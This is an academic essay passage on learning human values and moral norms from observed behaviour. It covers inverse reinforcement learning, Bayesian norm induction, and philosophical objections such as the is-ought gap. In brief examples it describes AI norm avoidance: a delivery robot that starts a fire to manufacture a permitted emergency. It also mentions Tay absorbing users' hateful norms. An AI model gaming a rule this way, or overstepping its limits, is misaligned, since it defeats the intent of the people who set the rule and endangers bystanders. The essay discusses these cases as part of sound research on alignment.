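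A less demanding standard requires only that the inferred reward function identify the best policies correctly. The Boltzmann model meets this standard as long as people take the best action more often than any other. The assumption that people always act optimally fails both standards when it is even slightly wrong.

The action people take most often isn't always the best one, even by their own standards. A father may want to be patient with his children but shout at them on four evenings out of five. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model infers that he prefers shouting by ln 4, or about 1.39. The model treats mistakes as random noise that should average out, so observing the same behavior for another year only strengthens this inference.

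Mistaken assumptions about patience are also harmful. Suppose a man would lose 1 point by spending this evening helping a friend revise, and would gain 2 points if the friend passed an exam in ten days. If his discount rate is 0.9 per day, the 2 points are worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to him tonight, so he stays at home. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.99 will conclude that he values the friend's success at less than about 1.1 points, and so that he cares about his friend at most about half as much as he really does. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount rate is wrong, none of the standard models is guaranteed to give the correct best policies. The same applies to mistakes about how the world responds to actions, such as the observer's mistake about Alice and the unlocked building.

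They expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results, but left this open. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when two functions rank all policies identically and can rise to 1. They concluded that very mild errors in the model of human choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. They did not establish how often this happens, but a developer still can't rely on a model merely because it is roughly right.

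One response is to build known human errors into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and others, whose programs infer a person's preferences along with specific failings, such as short-sighted planning or putting too much weight on the immediate future. Such a program might account for both the father's shouting and his apologies every morning by inferring that he wants to be patient but fails when he is tired. Others have tried to learn the planner from data, starting by assuming that people are roughly rational and then adjusting that assumption.

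These methods improve on treating every error as noise, but each covers only the errors its designers thought to include. Someone must also judge what counts as an error. A program that could explain any behaviour as weakness of will might infer that a man who never visits his mother wants to, even if he doesn't.

### Acting without knowing what people value

A system can also assign probabilities to many possible reward functions and consider them all when it acts, rather than committing to one. Suppose it gives a 90 percent chance that the woman with the lunch prefers sharing by 0.405 and a 10 percent chance that she prefers not sharing by the same amount. The expected value of sharing on her behalf is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.324, so it would share. If the choice were irreversible, it could wait or ask her first. Cooperative IRL builds on this idea by having a person and a machine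 act together while the machine is still unsure what the person wants.

Uncertainty helps protect a system from the overconfidence that a wrong model produces, but the system still needs assumptions. The 90 percent in this example came from the system's starting beliefs, and it will still be 90 percent after a thousand more lunches because both explanations predict the same behaviour. A system that started at 50 percent would have no reason to share or not to share, however long it watched.

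Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward function inferred from several experts produces the best behaviour in a new environment, even though it isn't the experts' real one. This is useful for a robot learning to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, as long as it can check that the conditions hold. The conditions are hard to check for moral conduct, because nobody can list every possible situation or say exactly how people's actions change them.

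### Values that people never get to show

Most people never have the chance to take a large bribe or hide a refugee, so a record of their conduct contains nothing about how they feel about such things, even though those feelings are part of their moral outlook. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the "value generalization problem". He gives the example that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. The problem grows as machines become more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes has to infer how people feel about more of them.

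Statistics can help predict some preferences that a person's behavior hasn't revealed. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band, because many similar listeners have already heard it. De Font-Reaulx argues that this won't work for outcomes that depend on somebody's personal circumstances, and can't work for things that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

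His solution is to infer values from other values. People want many things only because they lead to something else. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. Anyone who understands this can guess that she would rather not share a lift with someone who is sneezing, even if nobody has seen her in that situation. Similarly, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

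He calculates the value of an outcome by adding how much the person values it for its own sake to the difference it makes to other things they care about. Suppose Miriam believes vaccination will cut her risk of flu from 10 to 4 percent, and having the flu is worth −50 to her. The reduced risk is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3. If the sore arm from the vaccination is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her overall.

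De Font-Reaulx objects that IRL hides this structure. A program that saw Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it could then infer nothing about how she would act around sneezing strangers. This is a little unfair to IRL in principle, because the Q in the standard model already includes later rewards, so a program that knew about the flu could attribute the reward to staying healthy. But Miriam's choice fits either explanation, for the same reason that a reward could be moved to the moment of picking up a wallet.

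The cooking game seems to contain a real case of this. Putting an onion on the bridge helps the other chef only if she then picks it up. But for both groups, the learned reward was higher for an onion on the bridge than for the other chef having one (0.38 against 0.27, and 0.12 against 0.08). One likely reason is that each trace ended as soon as the onion reached the bridge. An agent with these values might keep leaving onions there for a chef who could not reach them, which would look generous but not help her.

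De Font-Reaulx's proposal is promising for values that depend on other values, and it probably covers most reactions to disasters, since people care about staying alive. It is less helpful with things people value for their own sake. If a man has never had the chance to betray a friend for money, his wish for health and comfort doesn't tell us whether he would do it. An observer would need to know how much loyalty matters to him, which he has had no chance to show. The paper contains no experiment, and it leaves open what a machine should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, as when a smoker thinks smoking is harmless.

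Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take a more structured approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate what a value means in practice from how much each person cares about it. Their system first learns to score behaviour on each of several named values. It then learns a set of weights for each person and adds up the weighted scores to get that person's reward function.

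For example, suppose a friend asks what you think of his terrible haircut. The truth scores 1 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, while a compliment scores 0 and 0.9. If the weights for honesty and kindness add up to 1, anyone who tells the truth based on these scores must give honesty a weight of at least 0.41. An observer can use that result to help predict what the same person would do in a case it has never seen, such as whether they would tell a colleague that his business plan is hopeless. Conduct in small matters can therefore help predict conduct in large ones, provided that people keep the same weights when the stakes rise.

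Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Somebody has to name the values in advance, and one of the two learning methods they combine uses comparisons between pairs of behaviours. When people make such comparisons, they are giving testimony, because they are judging cases. The method also adds up weighted scores, which leaves out people like McDowell's brave person, for whom danger stops counting as a reason at all.

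The route simulation also ran into difficulty because values can be correlated. If the quickest road is always the safest, a driver who takes it every day doesn't reveal whether she cares about speed or safety. An observer has to wait until the quickest and safest roads differ. With moral values, such cases may be rare, because honesty is usually also the kind, prudent and respectable thing to do.

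## Inferring the rules a community follows

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's conduct as evidence of that person's own values. But much of what people do follows rules they share with their community, and these rules can be very specific. Nichols points out that people in parts of Korea absolutely forbid marriage between first cousins, while people in Saudi Arabia permit it. In parts of south India, a person may not marry the child of their father's brother or mother's sister, but may marry the child of their father's sister or mother's brother. Even after recording every wedding in such a village for ten years, an observer might mistake the rule for a preference.

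### Habits, conventions and norms

On a wet morning at a tram stop, nearly everybody uses an umbrella, keeps left on the steps and waits in line. A camera would record three equally regular patterns, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes such patterns by what people expect of one another.

Using an umbrella is a shared habit, because people do it to stay dry and would do so even if nobody else did. Keeping left is a convention, because people do it when they expect others to and would happily switch if everyone else did. Waiting in line is a norm, which people follow even though they could often gain by pushing in. On Bicchieri's account, people follow such norms because they expect most others to follow them and believe others think they should. If either belief disappeared, many would stop.

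These beliefs can be false. Everyone in an office may stay until seven because each person thinks the others would disapprove of leaving at five, although none of them would. An AI system watching footage of the office could not tell that the belief was false.

Habits, conventions and norms differ in what people would do if others behaved differently, but an observer rarely sees this in a stable community and so needs other evidence. Sanctions are the most obvious kind. If a man pushes into a queue, somebody frowns or sends him to the back, but nobody scolds him for getting wet in the rain. The scolding is feedback for him, but a bystander can also learn from it without breaking any rule. A sanction is better evidence when it comes from someone who has lost nothing, since most people complain when they lose their place. Even then, it shows only that somebody enforces a rule, as a gang does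 when it punishes shopkeepers who don't pay.

Apologies and excuses reveal more about what people accept. A man who says "Sorry, I didn't see the queue" admits that the rule applies to him and names a condition that makes breaking it less serious. An observer who collected excuses would learn about exceptions, which obedience never shows. But excuses are mostly spoken, so this observer would be learning from what people say rather than from their conduct.

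When people follow a rule against their own interest, their behavior is evidence of the rule even if nobody states it. If a man who is late for work sees a gap at the front of the line and still goes to the back, habit and convenience are poor explanations. Such behavior is the most useful evidence for a system that is supposed to learn from conduct alone.

### Inferring a norm from what people give up

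Bayesian learning turns this evidence into a probability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a village has a rule against taking fruit from other people's fields. A hungry man then walks past ripe apples in his neighbour's field. If hungry people would walk past 90 percent of the time with such a rule and 20 percent without one, his restraint multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The probability rises to about 19 percent after one case, 52 percent after two and 83 percent after three. If the villagers had just eaten, they would probably walk past either way, and the observer would learn almost nothing.

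*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that learn norms in roughly this way. They live in a small world with orchards and a river, and gain reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly where few are left or the river is dirty, so everyone benefits if somebody cleans the river. Some agents are cleaners and some are farmers, and certain areas belong to particular agents.

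Each agent assumes that the others may be following a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms, such as a ban on entering other agents' territory to get apples. At every step, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if each norm were in force, then updates that norm's probability. Because it assumes that everybody shares the norms, it can combine evidence from different agents. An observer who inferred each agent's values separately might instead conclude that several of them happened to dislike apples.

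In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83 percent of these norms on average. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error, without reasoning about rules, needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms the newcomer believed in were real. These averages imply that it believed in about 13 norms, roughly nine of them false.

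Some of the false norms were near duplicates of real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt. Others came from mistaking a side effect for a rule. The cleaner never let the river get more than 55 percent polluted, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and concluded that moving was then forbidden. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmers' real duty to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to do this and often failed, so the newcomer gave the duty an average probability of only 0.4.

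Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced old agents with newcomers to see whether norms would survive from one generation to the next. Bans survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties often died out even when agents lived for 600, partly because only agents in the same role could demonstrate them.

In another experiment, three newcomers with no norms watched one another. Each tried out possible norms, the others took this as evidence that the norms existed, and all three came to believe in the same norms. Many of these served no purpose. AI systems that learn from each other's conduct could presumably invent rules in the same way, and an observer who arrived later would find everyone following them.

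The experiments support the claim that a learner can infer norms from conduct, but the researchers wrote the list of possible norms, let every agent see everything the others did, and gave the agents a strong motive to comply. They left out sanctions, which they say would provide both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it.

### How far a rule reaches

An observer who knows that a rule exists still has to work out what it covers. Suppose four people in a shared kitchen each get into trouble for leaving a mess they made. Their violations fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. The narrow rule would forbid only leaving one's own mess, which someone could do in 10 ways. The broad rule would also forbid ignoring other people's mess, so there would be 40 ways in all to break it.

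If all the violations a rule covers are equally likely, the probability of these four is (1/10)⁴ under the narrow rule and (1/40)⁴ under the broad one. The likelihood ratio is (40/10)⁴ = 256 in favour of the narrow rule. When several rules fit the evidence, each further example favours the smallest of them more strongly, which is called the size principle. If the broad rule had seemed ten times as likely at the start, the narrow one would still be ahead by 25.6 to 1. But a single scolding for ignoring somebody else's mess would rule out the narrow rule.

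May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle using the example of a friend who secretly picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it twelve times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are (10/6)¹², or about 459, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. If a manager inspected the kitchen only after people had cooked, the observer would see people scolded only for fresh mess, whichever rule was in force, so the four cases would be no evidence for the narrow rule.

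In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used the size principle to explain why people often treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. They argue that a learner could reach this distinction by ordinary statistical reasoning, because children mostly hear about things that somebody did. Moral nativists instead see the distinction as a sign of an innate moral grammar. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, reports that participants who saw examples of a person's action causing some outcome applied the rule to other actions with similar results, but not to people who had failed to prevent such results.

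*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the earlier research needed only one example of an intentional violation to infer that a rule covered acts alone. This is hard to explain by the size principle alone, since in the kitchen one example would favour the narrow rule by just 4 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people already expect rules to be about acts because most of the rules they have learned are. They offer this as an alternative to the view that the bias is innate.

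In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon wearers from one group as breaking a rule. The researchers varied that group's share of the population and asked whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

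If the rule covered everyone, four violations in a row from a group that made up 20 percent of the population would be a suspicious coincidence. When the violators came from a group that small, participants applied the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time. This rose to 39 percent when the two groups were equal in size and 48 percent when the violators' group made up 80 percent of the population. Participants therefore took group size into account and didn't simply assume that every group has its own rules.

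However, they were more inclusive than the size principle predicts. For the 20 percent group, the likelihood ratio is (100/20)⁴ = 625 in favour of a rule for that group alone. A learner with no initial preference would apply that rule to outsiders about 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the 80 percent group. Partington and colleagues also found this tendency in a study of 120 children. Those aged seven and eight responded to the sizes of the groups, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone.

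The island experiment provides little support for learning from conduct, because both groups behaved in the same way. Participants could learn the rule only through testimony, from a voice that told them which ribbons broke it. May objects to Nichols's theory as a whole on related grounds, because its evidence consists mainly of what parents or society consider a violation, and they may be wrong. He also notes that people often wrong each other by omission, as with unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner who expects rules to cover only acts needs extra evidence to recognise these wrongs, and cameras rarely record omissions.

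### Whose interests count for how much

People also have to decide how much weight to give family, friends and strangers when their interests conflict. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes how a child might learn this from a few choices. In its model, everybody assigns a weight to each of six principles: self, kin, one's own group, all people, those who have returned one's favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. The learner works out how much someone values another person by adding up the weights of the principles that apply to their relationship.

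Suppose a woman gives kin a weight of 0.3, her group 0.2 and all people 0.1. Her brother belongs to all three categories, so he counts for 0.6, while a neighbour counts for 0.3 and a foreigner for 0.1. If she can give 10 units of benefit to her brother or 15 to the neighbour, she will probably choose her brother, because 6 is more than 4.5. If the neighbour would get 25, she will probably choose the neighbour, because 7.5 is more than 6. An observer who sees both choices can tell that her brother probably counts between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much to her as the neighbour. The observer can also guess how she would treat a sister who has just moved back from abroad.

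The learner assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can learn about a neighbour it has never observed from a few choices by several others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It quickly worked out their weights but remained unsure about the other group.

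Some of those observations were judgements rather than decisions, so the learner relied partly on testimony. The researchers also gave it the six principles in advance and specified who was related to whom. They did not test the model against the choices of real people.

Working out other people's weights doesn't tell the learner which weights to adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways to choose them. In the first, external alignment, a learner moves towards the weights of the people it values, starting with a parent. If a girl values her mother three times as much as everyone else put together, and her mother gives the group a weight of 0.4 while the others give it 0.2, the girl will settle on (3 × 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.35. As she adopts these values, she begins to care about more people in her group, and their weights influence hers. An admired exemplar or a demagogue can influence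 her in the same way.

In internal alignment, a learner changes its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. Huckleberry Finn grows attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although the principles Huck grew up with give Jim little weight. Huck can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group. May describes a similar change in American attitudes towards gay people, which he attributes largely to people finding out that relatives and friends they already loved were gay.

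In one set of simulations, everyone began by favouring their family and group. When 25 percent of each generation became attached to somebody chosen at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they met often, impartial principles took around ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, principles changed little or not at all. The same mechanism can make people less impartial, because hatred of one outsider can reduce the weight a learner gives to outsiders in general.

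The researchers chose these attachments themselves, and the model does not work without them. In external alignment, a learner's difference from each person counts in proportion to how much it values that person. If it values nobody, no difference counts and every set of weights is equally good. A machine could therefore infer everybody's values precisely and still have no reason to adopt them. Its developers would first have to decide whom it should care about.

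### Learning from labelled stories

Some researchers give the learner examples already labeled as good or bad behavior. The children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* supplies these labels because Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the strip to train several models to tell from a written description whether an action was acceptable. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) reports that the classifier still performed well on common plot points from other stories and on summaries of science fiction plots, with little or no further training. These are better tests than more comic strips, because a model could do well on the strip by learning its style.

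Later work applied the classifier. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* explores whether it can steer a language model away from writing about bad behaviour, and *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) uses it to guide agents that also have tasks to complete. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), models also have to identify which social principle an action follows or breaks, which lets people check whether a model has matched a case to the right rule.

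Labelled stories solve the problem that the agents in the orchard struggled with, because the labels show that Gallant is following a rule when he shares his toys and that Goofus is breaking it when he doesn't. But the labels come from the strip's creators, and *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* acknowledges that they reflect the standards of one society at one time. A classifier trained on them learns what those creators thought children should do, but it cannot distinguish their rules of manners from their moral rules.

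### Moral rules and conventional rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In the standard experiment, a researcher describes a violation, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another country. Children tend to excuse the pyjamas in such cases but not the hitting, so researchers call the rule about pyjamas conventional and the rule about hitting moral.

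Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a system that learns all its norms from its surroundings can't make this distinction reliably. It would learn cruel norms from a cruel community by the same process that it learns decent norms from a decent one, so even its true moral beliefs are a matter of luck. Olson's main example is the chatbot Tay, but his examples also include a norm-learning system he built with his adviser, Ken Forbus. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, similarly warns that learning norms from data or by trial and error gives no guarantee of what a system has learned.

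Olson's remedy is to give the system "moral guard rails", a few very general principles, such as the wrongness of harming others, that no later evidence can override. The system would still learn conventions from the people around it. But if users told it to hate a group, it would check the demand against these principles and reject it, while recording that some people hold this view.

Olson also proposes a test based on Turiel's questions. Developers would first train a system on correct judgements, then on a second set with the judgements reversed and some false exceptions added, such as permission to harm people in coffee shops. A good system would change its judgements about pyjamas but not about hitting. Olson doesn't report any results, but the test would directly measure how far a system's values depend on its most recent training data.

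Olson takes seriously the objection that guard rails only replace luck in one's community with luck in one's developers. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society. However, they also leave more for the system to work out, such as what counts as harm. A system may also engage in what Alcaraz calls "norm avoidance", gaming a norm instead of respecting it. For example, a delivery robot that may cross private gardens only in an emergency might start a small fire to create one.

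Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether the distinction between moral and conventional rules holds up. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues argued in 2007 that researchers had mostly asked about simple playground harms. They asked adults about a wider range of harms, including an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Participants were much more willing to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was common practice, although it would have hurt just as much. Jonathan Haidt and others had earlier found that some people, particularly poorer participants in Brazil and the United States, considered harmless but offensive acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, wrong everywhere.

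Defenders of the distinction reply that people who accept the whipping may regard it as deserved punishment, and that people who condemn the flag cleaner may believe the act hurts somebody. These replies are plausible, but they make the distinction harder to use, because an observer would need to know what people believe about each act. The dispute is a bigger problem for Olson's test than for his guard rails. A developer can protect a rule that forbids harm without settling how people classify rules, but the test needs an answer key that lists which rules are moral, and people from different cultures would write different answer keys.

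A learner might be able to infer the distinction from how much people agree. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a claim was true everywhere or only relative to some standard. In the book that May reviews, Nichols compares this to an Australian child who thinks July is always a winter month until she sees films in which it falls in summer. Similarly, a system that observed many countries could notice that people disagree about marrying cousins but almost all condemn theft within their own community. But consensus depends on whom the system observes. In a slave-owning town, the system would put the rule that slaves must obey their owners in the same class as the rule against murder.

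## From what people do to what they ought to do

Suppose a system has overcome every difficulty discussed so far, so that it recognises what people are doing, infers their values correctly and knows every rule they follow. In the slave-owning town, it would know that owners value obedience, that they punish escape, and that nearly all of them think this is proper. The system would be right about all of this, but it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to obey an owner.

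*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) turns this into a general objection to learning ethics from conduct. The objection rests on the is-ought gap, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. In the modest version the paper uses, no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. "Lying is unethical" is normative because it guides action, whereas "Many people find deception to be unethical" only reports a fact about people. The word "values" makes the two kinds of statement easy to confuse, since it can mean either what people happen to want or principles that someone could defend.

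Even if nine people in ten hand in a lost wallet, concluding that one ought to hand it in requires a further premise. The premise might be that people ought to do what most people do, but that would also justify slavery wherever most people practised it. Kim and colleagues consider a broader premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They accept that it would complete the inference, but ask what facts could justify it, which again raises the problem of deriving what ought to be done from facts.

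Kim and colleagues argue that collecting data only from people who behave well does not solve this problem, because developers need a moral standard to pick these people out, and it would be circular to get that standard from a system trained on their conduct. Such people are also hard to find. Research on "bounded ethicality" shows that people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring job applicants from their own group. Developers also cannot simply rely on the opinions of moral philosophers, because experiments have found that irrelevant factors, such as the order in which cases appear, influence professional ethicists' verdicts.

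This objection is about arguments, but a learner doesn't have to argue. The boy on the tram may start returning lost things because he saw a woman do it, without deriving any conclusion from her conduct. If he does this reliably, he is competent in that respect. But in the slave-owning town, the same boy would have learned just as readily to report runaways, and he could not have worked out which lesson was good just by watching more. A system can therefore pick up good conduct by observation despite the is-ought gap, but the gap prevents developers from establishing by observation alone that the conduct is good.

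Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of norms. They argue that nobody can make sense of a moral choice without a standard for judging the options and a way to tell which facts are relevant. If someone is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders, the fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is relevant, but the doctors' average height is not. They complain that researchers commonly let people train a system or comment on its behaviour without asking whether the information these people provide is suitable.

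They also note that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. In the lunch example, the woman preferred sharing her lunch to keeping it by 0.405, but we can't tell from such a number whether keeping it would be wrong.

### Principles that observation can test

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid approach that gives observation a smaller role. Designers supply ethical principles that they can defend without appealing to the data. Each principle implies a "test proposition" about a planned action, and observation helps determine whether the proposition is true.

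One of their examples is an ambulance driver whose action plan is to use the siren and lights if they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner. The plan includes the driver's reason but does not mention patients, so it also covers a trip to collect lunch.

The designers then apply a generalisation principle. It requires the driver to be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reason could act the same way without destroying that reason. In logical notation, the test proposition is:

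◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C(a) means the siren and lights would get driver a there sooner, and A(a) means she uses them. The part beginning with ∀x means every driver x treats C as justifying A. P means all of this is physically possible together, and ◇ₐ means driver a can rationally believe it. Together, these mean she can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip.

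Researchers can now investigate how other motorists would react. If most would start to ignore sirens, there is evidence that the proposition is false and the plan unethical. If they would keep making way, the plan passes this test. The finding is a fact about motorists, but the principle makes it morally relevant. The test doesn't depend on how many ambulance drivers already abuse their sirens, whereas a behaviour clone trained in a city where they all did would abuse its siren too.

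Local customs can enter the calculation in the same way. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic from a side street, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, the same move could cause a crash. Kim and colleagues' second principle requires the action with the greatest expected benefit among those that pass the other tests, so it can allow the move in one country and forbid it in another. The system learns the custom but doesn't assume that every custom should be followed.

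A familiar weakness of the generalisation test is that its verdict depends on how one describes the plan. Suppose a woman goes to the bakery at eight to avoid the queue. If everyone who wanted to avoid the queue came at eight, there would be a queue at eight, so the test seems to condemn her. The problem disappears if her plan includes the fact that most people prefer to come later. Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. This should stop people from adding conditions just to pass the test, but a machine observing them would have to know their real reasons.

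Kim and colleagues do not defend their principles in detail or claim that the list is complete. A plan could therefore pass every test and still be wrong, as McDowell would expect of any moral code. They also require the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit if-then rules, which is not how language models work. Their proposal does show, however, that a system can rely heavily on observation without treating common behaviour as right.

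### Serving preferences instead of copying conduct

Stuart Russell, one of the originators of IRL, thinks the objection does not apply to his proposal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence. A robot that watches somebody make coffee should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself. Similarly, a machine that watched a thief take a woman's bag would learn that the thief wants money and that the woman wants to keep her bag, rather than learning to steal. It would have to take both preferences into account.

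This is a good answer to the charge that the machine would copy people's faults. But it assumes that machines ought to satisfy human preferences, which is itself a normative claim. That claim is much more plausible than the claim that machines ought to do what people do, because nearly every moral theory gives some weight to what people want. However, it still leaves open how much each person's preferences should count.

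Suppose the town has 60 owners who each gain 2 units of satisfaction from slavery, and 40 enslaved people who each lose 50. If everyone counts equally, the total is 120 − 2,000 = −1,880, and a machine that served preferences would oppose slavery. If each enslaved person counts for a twentieth as much as an owner, the total is 120 − 100 = 20, and the machine would support it. A learner like the one Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe might correctly infer from the owners' conduct that they use a weight of one twentieth, but that conduct gives it no reason to count everyone equally instead.

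Russell recognizes that preferences can be objectionable, and he discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that a wish for someone else to suffer should not count. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement about which preferences to serve. Preferences can also adapt to injustice. If an enslaved man has given up hope of leaving and now asks only for a better blanket, a machine that gave him one would do very little for him.

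### Better-informed preferences and considered judgements

Some philosophers look instead to what people would want if they were better informed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want.

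A machine could apply the idea by inferring people's beliefs along with their wishes, then predicting how the wishes would change if the beliefs were corrected. The observer who allowed that Alice might not know about the unlocked building was already taking the first step. The method would help with de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who thinks smoking is harmless. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extending it to all of humanity. Under his "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

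What people would want if they knew more is a factual question, but which changes count as improvements is a moral one. Nobody can check even the factual answer for people who know everything relevant. A slave owner who wishes he were a firmer master would become crueller if he got his wish. Learning more may not make people kinder either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to make others suffer, and such a man could learn every relevant fact and remain just as cruel. His conduct is wrong on Railton's own account of moral rightness only because that account adds the premise that the interests of everyone affected count equally.

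John Rawls described another method, reflective equilibrium, which works on judgements instead of wishes. A person starts with moral judgements she is confident in, leaving out any she made while frightened and any she stood to gain from. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure. For example, most people who believe they should always return lost property would revise that principle after considering a man who has dropped a gun on his way to shoot somebody.

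A language model has been trained on a great many moral judgements and could presumably do much of this work. But those judgements are testimony, so conduct would play at most a supporting role. The method also assumes that the starting judgements deserve some trust. Slave owners could adjust their judgements and principles until they were consistent, and might well still approve of slavery.

### Choosing whom to learn from

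Berberich and Diepold's plan to have machines imitate exemplars avoids learning from everybody, but it makes the circularity objection especially clear. Someone has to recognise a good person before the machine can learn from her, and this seems to require the knowledge the machine is supposed to acquire.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski answers this charge in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). She points out that people could refer to water long before chemistry by pointing to some and meaning "stuff like that". In her view, people can similarly use admiration to pick out good persons as "people like that", without first defining goodness. Admiration can be mistaken, so people should reflect on it, compare it with others' reactions and see whether it lasts. They then find out what virtue is by studying the people they still admire.

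Her answer shows that people can begin without a definition, but they still need some ability to evaluate, since admiring someone's character already involves seeing it as good. The comparison with water also fails when people try to correct their mistakes. Chemists can test whether a clear liquid is water, but two communities that admire different people have no such test. People in the slave-owning town might reflect on and discuss whom they admire, and still admire a gracious plantation owner as widely as before.

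One of Zagzebski's exemplars was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities for people with and without intellectual disabilities. In 2020, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused at least six women. Admirers had decades of evidence about his public life, but the abuse took place in private. A system trained on that public record might still have learned something good about living with disabled people, because the conduct it saw was admirable. But the system would have been wrong to assume that his private conduct was similar.

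Zagzebski's theory is also about beings who feel admiration. A machine that doesn't feel it needs people who do to choose its exemplars, such as the regional voters in Berberich and Diepold's plan. Those voters then set the moral standard before the machine has observed any exemplar.

### When people don't do what they say

Ethics professors may not be a safer choice of people to learn from, even though they spend their careers thinking about how to act. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other fields. They asked all three groups about things like voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against actual behaviour.

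The answers about meat show the gap between judgment and conduct most clearly. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of professors outside philosophy. A system that learned from what the ethicists ate would learn something quite different from one that learned from their moral ratings. The figures don't show which system would be right, because that depends on whether eating meat is wrong.

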